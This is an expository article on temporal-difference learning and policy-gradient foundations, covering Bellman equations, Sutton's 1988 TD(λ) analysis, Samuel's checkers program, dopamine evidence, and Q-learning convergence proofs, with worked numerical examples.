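# Temporal-difference learning and policy gradients as foundations of reward learning

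## The learning problem and its vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure success. No teacher supplies the right action. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it, so the program has to work out which actions deserve credit. Temporal-difference learning predicts future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one. Policy gradient methods adjust the behaviour directly, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward. Researchers developed both families on tasks whose reward a programmer could write down, such as winning a game. Both are now also used to train systems such as chatbots on rewards inferred from human judgements.

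### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the problem as an exchange between an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment responds with a reward r and a next state s′. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a task with a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action.

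"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that bears on the future. A single camera image is not a sufficient state if a robot also needs to remember what is behind it. Theorems that rely on the Markov assumption no longer apply when it fails. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists poor state design, hidden information and an environment that changes over time as possible causes.

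The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step is worth about 39 per cent of the same reward on the first. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In tasks made up of episodes that always finish, such as games, γ can equal 1.

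A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns each action a probability π(a|s) in each state.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, regardless of what π would choose, and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

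Any return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

There is one such equation and one unknown for each state. The equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1 or if every episode is sure to end.

A small task shows how this works. From state s₁ the agent can stop, which pays 2 and ends the episode, or continue, which pays nothing and leads to s₂. In s₂ there is only one action. Half the time it pays 16 and ends the episode, and half the time it pays nothing and leads back to s₁. Let γ be 0.8, and let the policy toss a fair coin in s₁. Then:

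V(s₁) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.8 × V(s₂) = 1 + 0.4 V(s₂)

V(s₂) = ½ × 16 + ½ × 0.8 × V(s₁) = 8 + 0.4 V(s₁)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(s₁) = 4.2 + 0.16 V(s₁), so V(s₁) = 5 and V(s₂) = 10. In s₁, stopping has an action value of 2 and continuing has an action value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so their advantages are −3 and +3.

### Prediction and control

Finding the values of a given policy is the prediction problem. Finding a better policy is the control problem, and the advantages show how solving the first helps with the second. Since continuing has the higher action value, the agent should always continue. By the policy improvement theorem, if the new policy's action in every state has a Q^π at least as large as V^π, then the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. Solving the Bellman equation again for "always continue" gives V(s₁) ≈ 9.41 and V(s₂) ≈ 11.76.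 The new value of s₁ exceeds the 8 given by Q^π because the agent now continues on every return to s₁, not just on the first visit.

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round strictly improves the policy until no improvement is possible. Since an MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, the procedure ends at an optimal policy. The optimal values V∗ satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices.

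Control methods can also improve the policy directly. The policy is then a formula π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and J(θ), the expected return from the start of the task, measures how good those parameters are. The policy gradient is the direction in which changing θ increases J(θ) fastest.

### Three sources of a value estimate

Dynamic programming computes values from a known model. It starts with any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the two-state task, starting from zero, the estimates for s₁ and s₂ are (0, 0), (1, 8), (4.2, 8.4), (4.36, 9.68) and (4.87, 9.74), and they continue towards (5, 10). The method requires the function p, and each full sweep visits every state, of which backgammon has about 10²⁰.

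Monte Carlo estimation needs no model. The agent follows the policy to the end of many episodes and averages the returns. Half of the episodes that start in s₁ return 2, a quarter return 12.8, and the rest pass through s₁ again before they finish. The average approaches 5, although no single episode returns 5. Sutton and Barto evaluated a fixed blackjack strategy this way, in a version of the game with 200 states. The rules of blackjack determine p completely, but simulating hands is easier and less error-prone than working out all the probabilities. After 500,000 games the estimates were very close to the true values. The method's drawbacks are that the agent cannot update its estimates until an episode ends and that individual returns vary widely.

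Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards another estimate. Suppose the agent moves from s₁ to s₂ with no reward, and its current estimate for s₂ is 8. It can revise its estimate for s₁ towards 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 at once, without waiting to see how the episode ends. Dynamic programming bootstraps too, from every possible next state. Temporal-difference learning bootstraps from the one next state that actually occurred, and its correction is proportional to the temporal-difference (TD) error:

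δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

The drawback is that the target is biased. The true value of s₂ is 10, so 6.4 is the wrong target and will remain wrong until the estimate for s₂ improves. A trace parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets a compromise between one-step lookahead (λ = 0) and Monte Carlo estimation (λ = 1).

With limited data, Monte Carlo estimation and bootstrapping can settle on different answers, as Sutton and Barto show with eight episodes from an unknown process with states X and Y. One episode starts in X, moves to Y with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in Y; six end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The obvious estimate for Y is 6/8, or ¾. For X, Monte Carlo estimation gives 0, the only return observed after X. Bootstrapping, repeated over the same data until it settles, gives ¾, because X led to Y with reward 0 and Y's estimated value is ¾. The estimate of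 0 fits the data perfectly, but ¾ should predict new episodes better if the process is Markov. If passing through X lowers the reward that follows Y, the state description omits relevant information and 0 may be closer to the true value.

### Tables, approximations and the source of the data

An algorithm can store one number per state in a table if there are few states, but with many states it needs function approximation, which computes those numbers from a formula with fewer parameters than there are states. In the classical linear case, each state has a list of features x(s), and its estimated value is the weighted sum w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …. Learning adjusts the weights w.

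One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a random walk over 1,000 states, divided into ten blocks of 100. Each block has one weight, which is the value estimate for every state in it, so a visit to one state changes the estimate for all 100. This saves memory and, more importantly, reduces the experience needed, since most states in a large task will come up rarely or never. But ten numbers cannot match a thousand different values, so someone has to decide which errors matter most. The usual choice is to weight each state's squared error by the share of time the policy spends there. In the leftmost block, the walk visits the state nearest the centre more than three times as often as the state at the edge, so the more visited state's value counts for more in the block's estimate.

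The data also depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that always takes the action that looks best may never find out that another is better. On 2,000 random problems with ten actions and a single state, this greedy method found the best action in only about a third of them. The agent therefore has to explore, which means acting differently from the policy it should end up with. On-policy methods learn about the behaviour policy b, the one that generates the data, including its exploration. Off-policy methods learn about a different target policy π, so they can also use records left by a human expert or an older controller. For this to work, b must at least sometimes take every action that π would take.

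Returns collected under b generally have a different expected value from returns under π. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each return by the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) for every action in the episode. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so no model is necessary. The corrected returns have the right expected value, but their variance can be infinite. Sutton and Barto give an example with one state and two actions. "Right" ends the episode with a reward of 0. "Left" ends it with a reward of 1 one time in ten, and otherwise leads back to the same state. The target policy always goes left, so the true value is 1. With data from a policy that chooses each action with equal probability, the estimates in ten separate runs had not converged to 1 after millions of episodes.

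### What "converges" can mean

The average of the corrected returns in this last example converges to 1 by the law of large numbers, because the returns are independent and have a finite mean. But it converges far too slowly to be useful. Sutton and Barto write that the estimates do not converge, which is strictly too strong. A claim that a method converges can therefore mean several things, and it helps to check which one is meant.

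Most of the methods share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The step size α sets how far each correction goes. If α stays constant, the estimate keeps moving with the latest outcomes and never comes to rest. Its average over many runs may still approach the right value, which is convergence in expectation (or "in the mean"). Convergence with probability one is stronger: the estimate from a single run settles on its limit, apart from a set of freak runs whose total probability is zero. The standard conditions on the step sizes for this stronger result are:

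Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞

The first condition makes the steps large enough in total to overcome any bad initial estimate. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to die away. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy both, and make the estimate a plain average of the targets so far. Steps of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on break the first condition, and on average half of the initial error never goes away. A constant step breaks the second. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee convergence, because the targets must also be suitable. According to Sutton and Barto, people seldom use step sizes that meet both conditions outside theoretical work, because learning is then slow or needs a lot of tuning, so many of the theorems assume step sizes that few people use.

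A method may converge to a global optimum, a setting of the parameters that no other setting is better than, or only to a local optimum, which no nearby setting is better than. For a linear value function fitted to Monte Carlo returns, any local optimum is also global. For neural networks, convergence to a local optimum is usually the strongest guarantee available, and some combinations of bootstrapping and approximation diverge, with errors that grow without limit.

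A convergence theorem that gives no rate does not establish how long a method takes to get close to its limit, which could be an hour or a century. For a Monte Carlo average of n returns, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many episodes.

### Reward learning

So far the reward has been given as part of the task, but writing one down is hard. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game, and nobody has a formula for something like a helpful answer. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons instead of writing it by hand. The result is often a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and stands in for human judgement during training. An algorithm must then alter the policy so that its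 behaviour scores higher, which is what temporal-difference and policy gradient methods do. These methods treat learned and hand-written rewards the same way, so a proof that they converge is not evidence that the reward matches what people wanted.

Authors also disagree about whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto place the computation outside, even when it happens in the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal. A separately trained reward model fits Sutton and Barto's view more naturally.

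### Notation

Notation varies by author. Sutton and Barto use lowercase letters for true values and capitals for estimates stored in a table. Much of the research literature uses capitals for both, with a superscript π for the true values of a policy.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | discount factor |
| α | step size |
| λ | trace parameter, from one-step bootstrapping (0) to Monte Carlo (1) |
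| δ | TD error |
| V, Q, A | state value, action value, advantage |
| π_θ | policy with parameters θ |
| J(θ) | expected return of π_θ |

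## Temporal-difference prediction, 1959 to 1988

### Samuel's checkers program

The earliest known program to learn from temporal differences played checkers on an IBM 704. Arthur Samuel described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and chose its move assuming that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of board features. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and had to learn their weights by playing.

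Nobody could supply the right score for a position in the middle of a game, so Samuel assumed that a score computed by looking ahead was more reliable than one computed from the position alone. At each turn, the program compared the score saved from its previous turn with the look-ahead score of the current position. Samuel called the difference "delta". A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had raised it should get more weight. The program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta and set the weights from those correlations, whereas later methods change the weights in proportion to delta.

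To test the method, Samuel had the program play against itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. Over 28 games the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what observers called "a better-than-average player". But learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point.

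Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that nothing in the procedure tied the scores to winning. If every position gets the same score, delta is always zero and nothing is corrected. To guard against this, Samuel had given the program one extra feature, its advantage in pieces, with a weight that learning could not alter. He described this feature as in effect part of the instructions that define the task. If the feature's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers better and better. Sutton objected that the adjustable features could still cancel the fixed one. Samuel had seen the program get worse during long runs of self-play, and had found that resetting the largest weight to zero started it improving again. He thought the reset freed the program from a local optimum. Sutton suggested that it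 may instead have freed the program from scores that changed little during a game and had little to do with who won.

Sutton also wrote that the program came to rival human masters, which is generous. In his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much better play but conceded that the program still could not outplay human masters.

### The adaptive critic

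Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) applied a similar idea to a control problem. The learner had to keep a pole upright on a hinge on top of a cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. The push that caused the failure could have happened many steps earlier.

Their system had two parts. One, now called the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the adaptive critic, learned to predict failure and used changes in its prediction to judge each push at once. If a push tips the pole into a position that has often led to failure, the critic predicts failure more strongly, and the actor can learn from that change without waiting for the pole to fall. Researchers did not develop a theory of how the actor and critic work together until around 2000.

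Successful balancing has no natural end, so the critic predicted a discounted sum and learned from the TD error δ. Sutton credits Ian Witten with the first proposal of an update of this kind, in 1977. Witten also sketched a convergence proof, but the theorem appears to be false. As late as 1988 nobody had proved that any temporal-difference method was stable or reached the right predictions. Sutton thought this was partly because researchers had studied these methods only inside larger systems. In his paper, he therefore left out actions and rewards and studied only how to predict the outcome of a sequence.

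### From the final error to successive changes

Suppose that each day a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday, giving 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

The two approaches are closer than they look. In Sutton's formal setting, the learner sees a sequence of observation vectors x₁, x₂, …, x_m and then an outcome z. Its prediction at time t is P_t = w·x_t, a weighted sum of the numbers in x_t. The conventional supervised method is the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960:

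Δw_t = α (z − P_t) x_t

The learner adds up these changes and applies them when the sequence ends. Each change depends on the outcome z, so the learner has to store every observation until then. If the outcome is the only reward and γ = 1, this method is Monte Carlo estimation with a constant step size.

The final error, however, is a sum of successive changes in prediction. If P_{m+1} stands for the outcome z, then:

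z − P_t = (P_{t+1} − P_t) + (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + … + (P_{m+1} − P_m)

For example, if the forecasts are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.6 and it then rains (z = 1), the first forecast's error of 0.5 equals 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.40. Putting this sum into the supervised rule and swapping the order of summation gives:

Σ_t α (z − P_t) x_t = Σ_t α Σ_{k≥t} (P_{k+1} − P_k) x_t = Σ_k α (P_{k+1} − P_k) Σ_{t≤k} x_t

The right-hand side is a sum of one term per time step, and each term is available as soon as the next prediction is. This is the TD(1) rule:

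Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t)

The first theorem in Sutton's paper is that TD(1) and the supervised rule change the weights by exactly the same amount over a whole sequence. TD(1)'s advantage is purely computational, in that the learner keeps one running sum of observations instead of the full list and spreads the arithmetic evenly over the sequence.

TD(1) applies each new change in full to every earlier prediction. In TD(λ) the effect fades with distance, by a factor of λ for every step back:

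Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) e_t, where e_t = x_t + λ e_{t−1}

The vector e_t is now called an eligibility trace. It records which observations came recently enough to share in the next correction, and each step needs only the previous trace and the new observation. At λ = 0 nothing remains of the past, and the rule becomes TD(0):

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) x_t

This is the supervised rule with the next prediction in place of the outcome. For λ below 1, the weight changes no longer match those of any supervised method.

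The method easily handles rewards that arrive along the way by replacing the difference P_{t+1} − P_t with the TD error δ. With discounting, the trace is multiplied by γλ at each step instead of λ. Predicting every day whether it will rain in exactly seven days is a harder case for the method, because each forecast is about a different day and no later forecast can correct it. Sutton's remedy is to also forecast six days ahead, five days ahead and so on, so that the next day brings a new forecast of the same event.

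### One update on a random walk

Sutton's test problem has seven states in a row, A to G. Every walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, where the outcome is 0, or G, where it is 1. The task is to predict the outcome from each of the five inner states, which means estimating the probability of ending at G. The true probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Each inner state has its own weight, so the predictions form a table.

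Suppose that all predictions start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the first walk goes D, E, F and then reaches G. The moves from D to E and from E to F bring no change in prediction. The only non-zero difference comes at the end, where it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With λ = 0.5 the trace at that moment is 1 for F, 0.5 for E and 0.25 for D, so their predictions rise by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The predictions after the walk are:

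| State | λ = 0, TD(0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1, Monte Carlo | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.667 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.833 |

TD(0) changes only the prediction for F after the first walk. If the same walk happens again, F rises to 0.595 and E changes for the first time, to 0.505. D first changes on the third walk, by 0.0005. The Monte Carlo update raises the predictions for all three states after the first walk, including D, whose prediction was already correct. Neither method is obviously better after one walk, so Sutton compared them by experiment.

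### The random-walk experiment

Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and ran TD(λ) on them with λ set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. He measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the learned predictions and the true values, averaged over the training sets.

In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly, changing its weights only after each full pass, until its predictions converged. With a small step size, the predictions always converged to the same values, regardless of their starting values. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1.

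In the second experiment the learner saw each training set once and updated after every walk. All predictions started at 0.5, and Sutton tried a range of step sizes for each λ. The supervised rule (λ = 1) was again the worst, this time at every step size. The best value of λ was now about 0.3. TD(0) was no longer the best because it passes information back only one state at a time, as in the example above. This matters little when the learner sees the data repeatedly, but it slows learning a lot in a single pass. Processing each walk backwards would avoid this problem, but the learner would have to store the walk and wait for it to finish.

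The problem suits temporal-difference learning well because it is small, the learner sees the true state at every step, and the process is Markov. The experiment shows that learning from the next prediction can work better than learning from the real outcome, but it does not show how often this happens on less favorable problems.

### Why a prediction can be a better target than the outcome

The estimate that best fits past data does not always best predict new data, as in the eight-episode example earlier. The result of the first experiment is therefore possible even though the Widrow–Hoff rule provably minimizes squared error on the outcomes in the training set.

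When the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state, the supervised rule converges to the average outcome that followed each state. A walk that visits E and later ends at A adds a 0 to E's average, whatever happened in between. TD(0) uses the same walk as evidence about which states follow E. If the walk went from E to D, the estimate for E is based partly on the estimate for D, which uses data from all ten walks because every walk starts at D.

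Sutton made this precise in a theorem about repeated presentations. The maximum-likelihood model of a process is the one that makes the observed data most probable. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, it puts the chance of heads at 0.7. For a Markov process, it sets the probability of moving from one state to another to the fraction of visits to the first state that were followed by the second. If the learner goes through a finite training set repeatedly with a small enough step size, linear TD(0) converges to the predictions that would be exactly right if this model were true. The theorem requires linearly independent observation vectors, a condition discussed below. In the eight-episode example, the resulting estimate for state X is ¾. Calculating the same answer directly takes memory proportional to the square of the number of states, and computing time that can grow with the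 cube. TD(0) never builds the model and needs memory proportional only to the number of states.

The theorem explains the results of the first experiment but only partly explains those of the second. Sutton argued that a method that converges to a better final answer should also tend to be better after its first steps. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that it does not prove that the method learns faster.

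He gave a more intuitive example from a game. Long experience has shown that a certain "bad" position leads to a loss 90 per cent of the time. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. A supervised method pairs the new position with the win and rates it highly, whereas TD(0) pairs it with the bad position and rates it poorly. TD(0)'s rating is better because the win was luck. If the true chance of winning from the bad position is 0.1, the result of a single game, either 0 or 1, estimates that chance with a typical error of 0.3, while an average over 100 earlier games has a typical error of 0.03.

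The argument fails if the outcome from the bad position depends on how the game got there. In Sutton's counterexample, the bad position usually loses but always wins when the new position came before it. Suppose that one in ten of the games that reach the bad position do so through the new one, and that these are the only wins. The bad position then has an average value of 0.1, and repeated TD(0) updates also give 0.1 to the new position, whose true value is 1. The supervised rule gives the correct value. TD(0) fails here because the states violate the Markov assumption. Raising λ reduces the error because the actual outcome then has more influence on the earlier state's value. Sutton expected the sequence of states to help more often than it misleads, but that depends on the problem and on how well the states are chosen.

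### The convergence theorem and its proof

Sutton also proved the first convergence theorem for a temporal-difference method. It covers linear TD(0) when the learner keeps receiving new sequences, rather than reusing a fixed training set, and updates its weights after each complete sequence. The theorem applies to any Markov process whose sequences end with probability one, whatever the starting probabilities, provided that the outcomes have finite expected values and the states' observation vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Under these conditions, there is a positive ε such that, for any initial weights and any step size α below ε, the expected predictions converge to the true values.

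The first step of the proof is to average the update over everything that could happen in a sequence. Let d_i be the expected number of visits to state i in one sequence, and D the diagonal matrix of these numbers. On the random walk they are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 for states B to F. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, let X have the observation vectors as its columns, and write v for the list of expected predictions and v∗ for the true values. After n sequences, the expected errors obey:

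v_{n+1} − v∗ = [I − α XᵀX D(I − Q)] (v_n − v∗)

Each sequence therefore multiplies the expected error by the same matrix. The remaining step is to show that repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks any error to zero.

The central step is to show that D(I − Q) is positive definite, which means that yᵀD(I − Q)y is positive for every non-zero vector y. Adding D(I − Q) to its transpose gives a symmetric matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and negative numbers or zeros elsewhere. The sum of row i is the probability that a sequence starts in state i, plus d_i times the probability that it ends directly from there. Neither term can be negative. On the random walk, the row sums are ½, 0, 1, 0 and ½. A standard lemma about such matrices then shows that D(I − Q) is positive definite.

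Linear independence makes XᵀX positive definite too, and from this Sutton deduced that every eigenvalue of XᵀX D(I − Q) has a positive real part. Multiplying by the matrix in square brackets scales the error component for an eigenvalue a + bi by 1 − α(a + bi). This factor has magnitude below 1 when α is less than 2a/(a² + b²). ε is the smallest of these bounds over all the eigenvalues, so when α is below ε, every component of the expected error decays to zero.

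The guarantee covers only convergence in expectation. Sutton conjectured but did not prove that the predictions from a single run would also converge if the step size shrank on a suitable schedule, and that TD(λ) would converge for λ between 0 and 1. Later proofs established that tabular TD(0) converges with probability one under the standard step-size conditions.

Linear independence is also a restrictive condition. A set of n independent vectors needs at least n components, so the learner must have at least as many weights as there are states. It can then represent any set of values exactly, as a table can. The theorem therefore does not cover function approximation, where convergence is much harder to guarantee. It also does not cover control, because it requires the process that generates the sequences to stay the same while the predictions improve.

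### Temporal-difference errors and dopamine

Temporal-difference (TD) learning grew partly out of psychological models of conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as when a dog salivates at a bell that comes before food. Sutton suggested in 1988 that animals might use a TD method. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed to a close match between the TD error and the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal.

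Before the monkey learns that the signal predicts juice, its predictions are zero. The TD error δ is therefore positive when the juice arrives, and the neurons fire above their normal rate. After training, the signal raises the predicted value, so δ is positive at the signal. When the juice follows, the reward and the drop in predicted value nearly cancel, so δ is close to zero. The burst of firing also moves from the juice to the signal. If the juice fails to come, δ is negative, and firing falls below its normal rate when the juice was due.

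Jeong and colleagues challenged this account in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They measured dopamine release in mice and reported patterns that standard temporal-difference models do not produce. In their alternative model, the animal looks back from a reward to work out which earlier events caused it. In *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning* (2025), Qian and colleagues gave mice rewards in addition to those that followed a cue. Unannounced extra rewards weakened the dopamine response to the original cue, but extra rewards with their own cue did not. A temporal-difference model could explain this difference once its states also represented the waiting time between trials, but the backward-looking model could not. The 1997 account has held up fairly well so far, but it depends heavily on assumptions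 about which states the brain represents. Researchers cannot observe those states directly, which makes the account harder to refute.

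## Q-learning and REINFORCE, 1989 to 1992

Sutton's 1988 methods predict outcomes under a fixed way of acting but don't select actions. Between 1989 and 1992, Christopher Watkins and Ronald Williams published methods for choosing them that need no model of the environment. Watkins's Q-learning estimates the value of every action, so the agent can pick the best one. Williams's REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, without storing action values. The main papers on both methods appeared in the same 1992 volume of the journal *Machine Learning*.

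### Q-learning

Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), started from the question of how animals might learn their best behaviour from experience. Biologists can calculate that behaviour with dynamic programming, but it is not plausible that animals do such calculations. In *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir, Watkins recalls reading the 1983 pole-balancing paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson and wondering why the algorithm worked. He found a framework in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. In the textbook, the whole MDP was known, so Watkins asked what an agent could learn if it lived inside an unknown MDP and saw one state at a time. One-step Q-learning was the simplest of several answers.

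The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in brackets is a TD error in which the value of the next state, s′, is the highest value in the current table for any action there. If s′ ends the episode, its value is zero.

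In the two-state task from the first section, the agent can stop in s₁ for a reward of 2 or continue to s₂. From s₂ it either receives 16 and finishes or goes back to s₁ with no reward, and γ is 0.8. If the table holds 2 for stopping and 8 for continuing when the agent goes from s₂ back to s₁, the target for s₂ is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, whatever the agent does next. Even if the agent always chooses by tossing a coin, its table will converge to 2 for stopping, 9.41 for continuing and 11.76 for s₂, which are the values under the optimal policy of always continuing.

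Q-learning is an off-policy method, but it does not need the importance-sampling ratios that can give off-policy Monte Carlo estimates high variance. Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s, and once both are given, the probabilities of the next state and reward do not depend on the policy. For the next action, the update uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent then takes.

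### Sarsa

Sarsa differs from Q-learning in one term. It uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is named after the data in each update: state, action, reward, state, action. If the coin in the example comes up "stop" after the agent returns to s₁, Sarsa's target for s₂ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 instead of 6.4. If the agent keeps choosing by coin toss, Sarsa's table converges to 2, 8 and 10, the values of that policy. Sarsa is an on-policy method, so the values it learns account for the reward the agent loses by exploring.

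Exploration can change which action is best. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes a three-state task in which two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The action worth 75.8 leads towards a state where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. If the agent explores half the time, that action is worth 58.6 and the safer one 58.8. A robot that will keep exploring in a dangerous place may therefore do better with Sarsa. If exploration is only a temporary way to find the best policy, Q-learning's values are the relevant ones.

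The two updates coincide if the agent always takes the action with the highest current value, but without exploration neither method has a guarantee.

### Why Q-learning converges with a table

The proof has two parts. The first concerns an idealised update that uses the true probabilities and changes every entry at once. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward. The Bellman optimality operator B turns one table into another:

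(BQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

The optimal action values Q∗ are the one table that B leaves unchanged. To see that B moves every other table closer to Q∗, let ‖Q − Q′‖ be the largest difference between corresponding entries of two tables. The best entries for a state in the two tables cannot differ by more than ‖Q − Q′‖, and neither can an average of such differences. The operator then multiplies by γ, so:

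‖BQ − BQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖

When γ is below 1, an operator with this property is a contraction. Setting Q′ = Q∗ shows that each application of B multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the two-state task, starting from zeros, the entries for stopping, continuing and s₂ become (2, 0, 8), then (2, 6.4, 8.8), then (2, 7.04, 10.56), and approach (2, 9.41, 11.76). The largest error falls from 11.76 to 9.41 in the first round, a factor of exactly 0.8.

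Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues give the resulting bounds in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring it below 0.1. If no entry in the table is off by more than ε, the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the table could reduce the return by up to 2, out of a possible 10.

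The second part of the proof replaces the true probabilities with experience. Q-learning sees one next state instead of an average over all of them, but given the current table, its target is right on average:

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) = (BQ)(s, a) + noise with mean zero

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that this works because the table stores action values. In the Bellman equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average, and the maximum of noisy samples is too high. For example, if two actions each pay +1 or −1 with equal probability, both are worth 0, but the larger of two sampled payments is ½ on average. In the equation for Q, the average over next states is outermost, so a single sample estimates it without bias. (The table entries inside the maximum are themselves noisy, so Q-learning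 can still overestimate values early on.)

Stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that take small steps towards noisy targets, gives roughly the following argument that Q-learning converges. Suppose that from some time on, every entry in the Q-table is within D of its optimal value. Each update then moves an entry towards a target whose average is within γD of the optimal value, where γ is the discount factor. With suitable step sizes, the noise averages out and the old error fades, so every entry eventually stays within a margin only slightly larger than γD. The same reasoning then applies to the smaller margin. At γ = 0.8, a margin of 10 shrinks to just over 8, then to just over 6.4, and eventually to zero. A full proof must first show that the entries stay bounded.

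Jaakkola and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It implies that, with probability one, Q-learning converges to Q∗ and tabular TD(λ) converges to the correct predictions. Tsitsiklis obtained a similar result for Q-learning at about the same time.

### The original proof

Watkins sketched a proof in his thesis that Q-learning converges, but Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, told him that it did not establish convergence with probability one. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first complete proof, using an imaginary card game to repair the sketch.

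Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size α from one step of the agent's experience. The cards form a deck with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial Q-values. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, using only the cards below from then on. On tails, the player looks for the next matching card. A player who reaches the bottom receives the initial value of Q(s, a), and the game ends.

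The game's rules mimic the Q-learning update, which gives weight α to the newest experience and 1 − α to everything older. Watkins and Dayan showed that after n steps, the Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal action values of the game played with n cards. They also showed that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities converge to those of the real environment, so its optimal values converge to Q∗.

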